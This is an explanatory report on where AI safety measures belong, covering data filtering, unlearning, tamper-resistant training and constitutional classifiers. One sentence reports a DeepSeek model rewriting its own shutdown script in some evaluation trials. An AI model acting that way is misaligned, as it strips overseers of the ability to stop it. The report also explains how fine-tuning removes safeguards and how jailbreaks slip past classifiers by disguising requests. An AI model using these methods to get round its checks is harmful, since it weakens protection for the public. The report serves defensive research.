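# Where to place safety measures in an AI system when models can be fine-tuned, connected to search, or run locally

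## The layers of an AI system and which of them a user can remove

An AI chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. The model takes in text and produces text. The software controls who can access the model, adds instructions to each request, and checks the model's inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

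Developers, companies and governments can try to prevent harm at five layers of an AI system: the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the service that hosts the model, the application that people use, and the world in which they act on its output. A safeguard is any measure at these layers that aims to stop the system from causing or assisting harm. The number of layers between a person and a harmful answer depends on how that person reaches the model. A visitor to a company's website faces all five, while someone who has downloaded the weights to a laptop faces fewer and can remove some of those.

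### How a model acquires knowledge and habits

Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining. Developers collect and clean an enormous amount of text and run it through a neural network, which is made of simple calculating units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called weights. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and over billions or trillions of examples they come to encode grammar, facts and skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run, copy and change the model.

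Developers can first prevent harm when they choose the training text. They can use data filtering to remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, so that the model never learns from it. Filtering is hard at the scale of a training dataset because filters make errors, the text is in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it alters the same weights. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to improve it in that field. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline harmful requests. This refusal training leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which xAI reports that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific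 training data.

### One request, followed through a hosted chatbot

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights, and people reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. The provider can therefore run each request through an input classifier before the main model receives it. The classifier is a separate model that blocks requests it classifies as harmful, such as a question about how to grow a dangerous bacterium. LlamaGuard, for example, is a language model fine-tuned for this task.

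If the request passes, the application puts a system prompt in front of it. These standing instructions might set a tone of voice, limit the chatbot to one subject or restate what it must refuse. The xAI framework lists system prompts as a safeguard separate from safety training and filters.

The model's weights then determine how it responds. In pretraining, the model may or may not have learned the method for growing the bacterium, and refusal training may or may not lead it to decline. If it answers, an output classifier examines the question and the answer together, and the extra context helps. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes how the same guard model can classify a prompt as safe but detect the problem when it is also given the response.

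At this point, a service can also switch to a less capable model instead of blocking a request, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does when a safeguard flags a biology query. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early company data in which more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch. The safeguard still caught many harmless questions, and Anthropic changed it in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches in the company's own tests. A provider can make a correction like this for all its users at once, even after launch.

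Account monitoring works more slowly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes preparations for the GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption". The last amounts to searching past use for signs of abuse and acting against the people responsible. Signals about a user can also change how the model responds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This safeguard needs a service that keeps accounts, so the same weights running on a private machine would receive no flag.

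The last layer is outside the AI system, where someone tries to use the answer. That person still needs a sample, equipment and some skill, and other people may notice what they are doing. Measures at this layer include firms that synthesise DNA screening their orders, and response plans for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence so far on how well most of these measures work against harms that involve AI.

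### What fine-tuning, retrieval and open weights change

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The training changes the weights, so it can also change the refusals they encode. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a classification of ways to govern AI at the point of use, concludes that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but that controls on the platform outside it can persist.

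In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. It often uses semantic search, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning rather than by shared words. RAG doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can give a model its own manuals or last week's news without retraining it. A retrieved document can also supply knowledge that data filtering kept out of the model's training.

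An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People can run it on their own machines or pay an inference provider to run it in the cloud, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains. The downloaded weights retain the effects of pretraining and refusal training. The download does not include the developer's account monitoring, or its classifiers unless the developer publishes them too. Even then, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable such external tools.

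DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that offers both a hosted service and downloadable weights, made this distinction in a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Under the policy, the weights need their own approval even if the hosted service has been cleared, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy's status is uncertain because the document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

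Five common kinds of access leave the layers in different states:

| Kind of access | Training data | Weights | Hosting service | Application | World outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | In force | In force | In force | In force; the provider writes the system prompt | In force |
| Hosted fine-tuning | In force, but new examples can add knowledge | Open to weakening by the customer's examples | In force, if the provider applies its classifiers and monitoring to the tuned model | Optional; the customer writes the system prompt | In force |
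| Company application with retrieval, on a hosted model | In force, but documents can fill the gaps | In force | In force, though the provider may know only the company and not its users | Optional; the company chooses prompt, documents and extra filters | In force |
| Open-weight model served by a third party | In force | In force, unless the host serves an altered copy | Optional; the host decides | Optional; host or customer decides | In force |
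| Local copy | In force until someone retrains the model or adds documents | Removable | Gone, unless the user installs classifiers; no account monitoring | Optional; the user decides | In force |

"In force" means only that the user's kind of access does not remove the layer. The developer may never have built that layer, for example if it did not filter the training data. The fourth row, an open-weight model on someone else's server, is probably the easiest to misjudge. It looks just like hosted chat to the user, but its classifiers and monitoring depend on a host that may have had no part in building the model.

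### Unwilling and unable

A model that learned in pretraining how to grow the bacterium, and then went through refusal training, has been trained to decline to explain the method. A model whose developers kept the method out of its training data is unable to explain it. A visitor to a hosted chatbot may hardly notice the difference, since neither model gives a useful answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who holds the weights. That person only has to remove the first model's tendency to decline, because the knowledge is already there, but would have to teach the second model the subject.

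Developers would like to remove knowledge from models after training, using techniques called unlearning. Casper and colleagues doubt that these techniques work well yet. Models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and researchers have found it difficult to remove afterward. This difficulty is the main reason for interest in filtering pretraining data.

Filtering knowledge out of a model also has limits. In a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, a model that knew almost nothing about biological threats still answered questions on them effectively when the prompt contained a textbook or a scientific paper. Filtering can also make a model less useful. Attacking a computer network takes much the same knowledge as defending it, and it remains an open question whether filtering can remove the ability to attack without also removing the ability to defend.

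A classifier can block a model's answer, but it doesn't change what the model is able or inclined to do, so it protects only where someone runs it. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a Chinese newspaper report (赵, 2026), DeepSeek's policy requires evaluators to ask what a model can do, then whether it is inclined to do it, and then whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk enough. Far fewer safeguards are available when a model is released with open weights.

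### Losing safeguards by accident and removing them on purpose

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes to get better summaries might unintentionally make it refuse less often. Casper and colleagues list both benign and adversarial fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. Several of the experiments they cite used providers' own fine-tuning services, so the problem is not limited to open-weight models.

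A company can also lose safeguards by changing supplier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that most closed models that developers access through an API have some built-in protection, such as filters on input and output. A team that moves its product to an open-weight model has to notice that these protections are missing and add its own.

Other people remove safeguards deliberately. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a person who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

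According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, external safeguards that a developer ships with open weights are trivial to disable, but they can still prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build into their products. For example, a school that leaves a content filter on may benefit a good deal from it, even though any programmer could delete the filter and it does nothing against a determined attacker. François and colleagues argue that casual abuse, inappropriate deployment and the mistakes of well-meaning developers account for many of today's most pressing AI risks. If they are right, removable safeguards deserve more credit than they usually get in arguments over open weights. Deliberate misuse could still matter just as much, since one rare case could outweigh many accidents.

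### Where to intervene, where to test and where to place assurance

The best layer for a safeguard, the best layer for testing, and the layer about which someone can make a sound safety claim may all be different. People debating placement tend to treat the choice of layer as a single question.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rate curating training data among the most important ways to reduce the risk from open-weight models. To measure that risk, they recommend full-access audits, in which auditors hold the weights and can retrain the model to find out how bad the worst case is.

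OpenAI tested its hosted model GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal training, with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off. The company notes that such a test measures only one layer of its defences. The result probably understates the protection on the hosted service. It would also be a poor guide to what could happen if the weights were public, because nobody in the test retrained the model.

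The result of a safety evaluation can depend heavily on which layers of the system are tested. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active, according to ChinaTechNews. The 12% figure is relevant to people who use a service with those filters, and the 40% figure to people who run the weights without them. This is one behaviour in one evaluation, so it is thin evidence about filters in general.

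Assurance is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Engineers in other industries write up such arguments as safety cases. François and colleagues hold that nobody can give assurance for AI without considering an intended use, because a level of error that a school can tolerate may be unacceptable in a hospital. On this account, a developer can filter the data and test the weights and still be unable to vouch for a hospital's system, because the developer has never seen its documents, prompts and staff. The hospital knows its own use but may be unable to test the weights.

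People hold four competing views about where safety measures belong. Some favour the training data and the weights, because these layers go with every copy of a model. Others favour the service around the model, where a provider can monitor use and fix failures. More sceptical people expect safeguards on AI systems to fail often enough that the main defences should be elsewhere, such as at DNA suppliers and in computer networks. A fourth group thinks the most important decision is whether to release the weights, because a developer cannot undo a release.

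## The view that safety belongs in the training data and the weights

People who want safety measures in the training data and the weights argue that these measures stay with a model when it is downloaded. A developer that publishes weights loses control of the prompt, the filters and the hardware, but every copy still lacks what the model never learned and comes with the refusals it was trained to make. For open-weight models, this is therefore the only layer a developer can count on being there when somebody uses the model.

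Supporters of building safeguards into the weights aim to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that few people manage it, but Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Researchers therefore judge these safeguards by their tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computing power and skill it takes to undo them.

The same reasoning applies, with less force, to hosted models. Classifiers will miss some jailbreaks, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can reveal less when they do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Deep Ignorance* that if testers retrain a model in many different ways and still can't bring out a dangerous ability, they have good reason to think the ability is absent, and much better evidence than a refusal would give them.

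### Filtering the data before training

*Deep Ignorance* is also the most detailed public test of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a training dataset, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the removed knowledge.

Their filter has two stages, a keyword search and then a classifier. For the search, the researchers used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology, and a program looked for those terms in every training document. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into training. The classifier, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, then estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain the unwanted material. An ordinary article that happens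 to mention pathogens can pass at this stage. The classifier needed an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train the model, and the keyword search needed even less.

The team trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team removed every document that the keyword search flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total, without having the classifier review them. For a third, the team used the keyword search alone until the last 50 billion tokens, when the classifier also reviewed the flagged documents and about 5% of documents were removed. Most of the knowledge missing from both filtered models is therefore due to a rather crude keyword rule, which also removed many harmless documents.

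The researchers measured what the models knew with a multiple-choice exam called WMDP-Bio, which covers expert knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, when random guessing should score 25%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model has to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

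Next the team fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid the best of the safeguards added later. This may be the more useful result for a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own purposes and doesn't want to weaken its safeguards.

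O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much protection, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, which could be the expensive part. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and exams. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data will be a bigger obstacle than computing, though they add that nobody yet understands well how data quality affects an attack's success. If they are right that data is the bigger obstacle, filtering protects best when the dangerous text is scarce and poorly when it is in public archives.

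### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

A model whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know the answers without help, and a layperson could easily find them in the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

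Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards that the team added after pretraining, did better here. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, and models trained this way often failed to pick out the answer even when the supplied text contained it. Filtering and circuit breaking thus cover different weaknesses, and the team found that a model with both was harder to attack than a model with only one. None of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

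It isn't obvious how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, in which case the model adds little. But a model could help someone who has the paper and can't understand it. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a model ignorant of a subject may also be worse at finding and combining sources on it, since human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. A short abstract that contains the answer is an easy case, while a real project would involve many documents, some of them wrong or irrelevant.

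On a hosted service, the same property could even be useful. A provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the model, store it in a database, and give access only to users it trusts.

### Finer filters and larger models

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents will discard a long article because of one harmful paragraph, or keep the paragraph because the rest is harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead labelled individual tokens and left the flagged ones out of what the model learns to predict. Their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Token filtering reduced the largest model's performance on medical text to what an unfiltered model reaches with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute.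 With document filtering, the model performed as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

A common worry about filtering is that a model never trained on a subject can't learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by giving their models the same refusal training, with medical questions as the ones to decline. The model trained with flagged tokens removed declined twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one and was no more likely to decline ordinary requests. The model filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford argue that a model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar, which is fairly easy. But it can't tell one forbidden subject from another, so a developer couldn't train it to handle neurology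 and infectious disease differently.

Maiwald and colleagues studied the same question in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The researchers trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect was again larger in larger models. Undoing the filtering also cost more in larger models, but still less than $80 at 3 billion parameters. Most of the necessary data is public, so scarce data offers little of the protection here that it might offer against someone trying to make a bioweapon with a chatbot.

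The average also obscures large differences between viruses. About three quarters of the damage to the 3-billion-parameter model's language modelling came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In a 650-million-parameter model, performance on influenza A had recovered by the first measurement, after at most about $2 of computing. The filter is therefore much less useful to a developer worried about pandemic flu than the headline result suggests.

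Nobody has run these experiments on a frontier-sized model, and the existing trends don't agree well enough to extrapolate. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need a smaller amount of hostile fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in models that had all trained on the same amount of data. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, so the benefit of scale could eventually reverse.

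### Why it is harder to remove knowledge afterwards

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before training begins, and correcting a mistake can mean training again from scratch. Unlearning would avoid this because it works on a finished model. In one widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), training pushes the model's internal representation of a forbidden subject towards a random direction while holding its representation of other subjects in place.

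In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model that had undergone unlearning with RMU began with much worse predictions of medical text than any of the filtered models, but fine-tuning restored the knowledge almost at once. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with flagged tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model.

The likely reason is that unlearning mostly makes knowledge hard to reach but leaves it in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay underneath. An attacker needs few examples to get through the wrapper because the model already knows the subject, whereas a filtered model has to learn it. This is the same as the difference between an unwilling model and an unable one, except that an unlearned model appears unable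 in ordinary tests.

Casper and colleagues observe that researchers who propose an unlearning defence often report that it resists thousands of hostile examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute says that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

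Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried moving the removal into pretraining. They first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the text becomes more predictable. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction on some of the discarded medical documents, making that text less predictable. Then they counted how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

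| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, while RMU multiplied it by about 1.5. General performance hardly suffered, though the models got somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to preserve. Encouragingly, the advantage of suppression grows with model size. But the attacker's work is still tiny in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every model in the study eventually regained the lost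 ability.

These figures seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The models differ in size and subject, but the difference in what was measured probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a filtered model predicts the text of medical papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer exam questions. A model can presumably get better at predicting papers by learning their style and vocabulary, well before it learns the facts. Anyone quoting a figure for tamper resistance should say which ability the attacker was trying to recover.

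O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace knowledge with falsehoods by rewriting their biology documents to contain errors and mixing them into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' exam scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

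### Training a model to withstand tampering

A developer can also prepare a model for attack by attacking it during training. The method borrows from adversarial training, in which a system practises against simulated attacks, except that here the simulated attacker changes the weights and not the prompt. The aim can be written as an optimisation problem:

```
choose θ to minimise:   the largest value of Harm(a(θ)) over all attacks a in S
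subject to:             Usefulness(θ) ≥ u
```

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release. S is the set of attacks the developer expects, for example all fine-tuning up to a certain number of steps, and a(θ) is the model after one of those attacks. Harm measures how much dangerous help the attacked model gives. The second line requires the model's ordinary performance to be at least u. Without this requirement, setting the weights to random noise would be a trivial solution, since the model would be safe but useless.

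Nobody can search through every possible attack, so researchers solve an easier problem. The version in Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a method called TAR, is in slightly simplified notation:

```
choose θ to minimise:   λ₁ · E[ H(a(θ)) ]  +  λ₂ · R(θ)
```

E is an average over a sample of simulated attacks, used in place of the worst case. H is a penalty that is low when the attacked model is still safe. R penalizes the loss of ordinary abilities. It rises when the model predicts harmless text badly or when its internal activity on that text drifts from that of the model before this training. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. At every step, the training procedure copies the model, lets a simulated attacker fine-tune the copy, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same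 attack would be less effective.

The choice of H makes a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose an H that made the attacker's training on dangerous knowledge go as badly as possible, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. They had more success with an H that rewards the attacked model for staying uncertain, spreading its predictions evenly over many possible words. The simulated attacker then eventually made no progress at any point in its training.

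In TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited means, who might fine-tune for 500 steps. They exclude anyone willing to spend a significant share of the original training cost, because such a person could train their own unsafe model. That is reasonable, but it leaves a wide range of budgets in between. Several thousand steps of fine-tuning cost far more than 500 but still almost nothing compared with pretraining.

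Defending against longer attacks with TAR takes a lot of computation because it simulates a new attack for every adjustment of the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method that needs less computation. PATCHER runs one long simulated attack and records the total change in the weights. It then trains the model to stay safe with that change added, and reuses the change for many adjustments before simulating another attack.

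PATCHER makes a model less likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning, but sometimes only slightly. After fine-tuning on one collection of harmful examples, a small model with PATCHER complied with 18% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on a different collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases, at 91% and 97%, though these figures come from the developers of a competing method. Casper and colleagues object that researchers train such defences against a narrow class of attacks, while real attackers can use any method. Independent comparisons such as *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, are therefore stronger evidence than a developer's own tests.

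### When in pretraining to introduce safety measures

Developers who want to build safety into pretraining also have to decide when to begin. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and varied only when the safety measures began. They began at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Each model trained only on safe text until the measures began, so the model that never received them trained only on safe text throughout.

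Besides removing material, the researchers had a language model rewrite harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In some models, they also inserted a special marker into harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two. As the model writes an answer, a method the researchers call SafeBeam can then follow several possible continuations at once and drop those after which the model assigns the marker a high probability.

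The best time to start the safety measures depended on how the model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, models that started them after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both right after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe right after pretraining. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model with the 20% start kept its safety best. With SafeBeam, an immediate start was best at all three stages, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. Against jailbreaks, however, a start at 20% or 60% worked better even with SafeBeam.

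Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average scores on standard tests were 37.2% for an immediate start, 36.7% for a start at 20%, 35.6% for a start at 60%, and 36.1% for safe text only. Models with an early start were also slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their design is flawed because models that start on safety material earlier also see more of it. They answer that more material did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity alone can't explain the results. The study is still one experiment on one small type of model. SafeBeam is software around the model, and anyone with the weights can leave it out, so the results with ordinary sampling are the relevant ones for an open release.

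Glarou and Jaggi borrowed this design to test when suppression should start. A late start again gave the most resistance. In their model of 521 million parameters, the attacker needed 16 times as much text as with filtering alone when suppression began 60% of the way through training, and 13.5 times as much when it began at the start. However, starting immediately did less damage to biology at that size, and its disadvantage shrank as the models grew. They guess that a model early in training hasn't yet separated medicine from neighbouring subjects, so suppressing medicine harms the others, and that larger models separate them sooner.

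### Knowledge, attitudes and skills

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that removing harmful text made models durably safer, whereas Sam and colleagues found that a model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. These results seem contradictory, but the first study tested models for specialised knowledge and the second tested them for compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply, which need no particular facts. A model may even need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both results.

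Casper and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Filtering out an entire field of science or engineering seems to produce durable safeguards, while filtering out attitudes, or a niche topic within a field, does not. They don't settle why filtering works less well for niche topics, but one plausible reason is that a model trained on the rest of the field needs very little to fill in a small gap. Results also depend on the details of the filter, and in one test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, filtering had little effect.

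This is awkward for developers, who would usually prefer to remove only a narrow topic. Removing all of virology would also remove much that doctors and vaccine researchers want. Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument for a related reason. Their classifier finds text about a subject, but developers want to find the text that gives a model a dangerous ability, and the two only partly overlap.

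Hacking is probably the hardest case, because attack and defence rely on mostly the same knowledge and both require programming skill, which is one of the main things people want from a language model.

One response is to give different users different versions of a model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. During pretraining, text on virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the shared part of the network, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. Switching the module off removes about as much virology knowledge as filtering the subject out of the training data would. A developer could give the full model to vetted researchers and publish a version without the module. In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear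 physics and an uncommon programming language, one training run came close to matching five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute.

The ablated models also resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtered ones, but Roland and colleagues tested this with only about half a million tokens and expect that a better-equipped attacker would recover part of what was missing. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while general programming stayed in the shared part of the network. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can separate the literature on computer security from everything else, but leaves open whether anyone can separate the skill of attacking software from the skill of writing it.

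## The view that safety belongs in the service around the model

Some people want to put the main safety measures in the service around the model. A provider that hosts a model can leave the ability to attack software in the weights and block requests that try to use it. If it keeps the weights to itself, it can check every request and answer, look for patterns across an account, update its defences within days of a failure, and withdraw a faulty model, none of which it can do for a copy on someone else's computer.

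The service can also apply different safeguards for different users of the same model. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. If Anthropic had instead filtered hacking out of the training data, these organisations would also have lost the model's hacking abilities.

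### How a provider builds a classifier

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. One example in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers use the rules to generate a very large number of artificial training examples, from which the classifier learns to separate allowed from forbidden content. They add large pools of harmless text so that it learns not to flag ordinary requests.

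Researchers change what a classifier blocks by editing its rules, generating new examples and retraining it. Anthropic did this when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. It described harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and checked that the retrained classifier still caught harmful requests. The classifier now allows far more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, but still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

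The first constitutional system had two classifiers. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about this research, describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many forbidden questions.

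### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the two-classifier design by disguising a request or an answer so that it looked harmless when a classifier checked it alone. The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of advanced science questions correctly without them, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The researchers don't find this loss of capability reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces capability even less.

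An exchange classifier, which checks the request and answer together, replaced the separate input and output classifiers. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it used 50% more computing. A small classifier was then added to save money. It screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive because it only flags traffic for a second check and doesn't refuse anything itself.

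The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model already computes as it writes:

```
p = σ(w · a + b)
```

Here a is the list of those internal numbers at one token, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

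Probes are hard to train because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it didn't learn to flag harmless openings. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. In use, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

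The team paid people to attack each system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the two-classifier design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
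|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and convincing. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the attackers succeeded so rarely that chance could explain much of the difference, and the team changed the questions and the guarded model between some of the rounds. Anthropic's headline 87% fall in wrongful refusals is measured against the 0.38% rate it reported in 2025. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the team's rebuilt version of the older design, shown in the first row.

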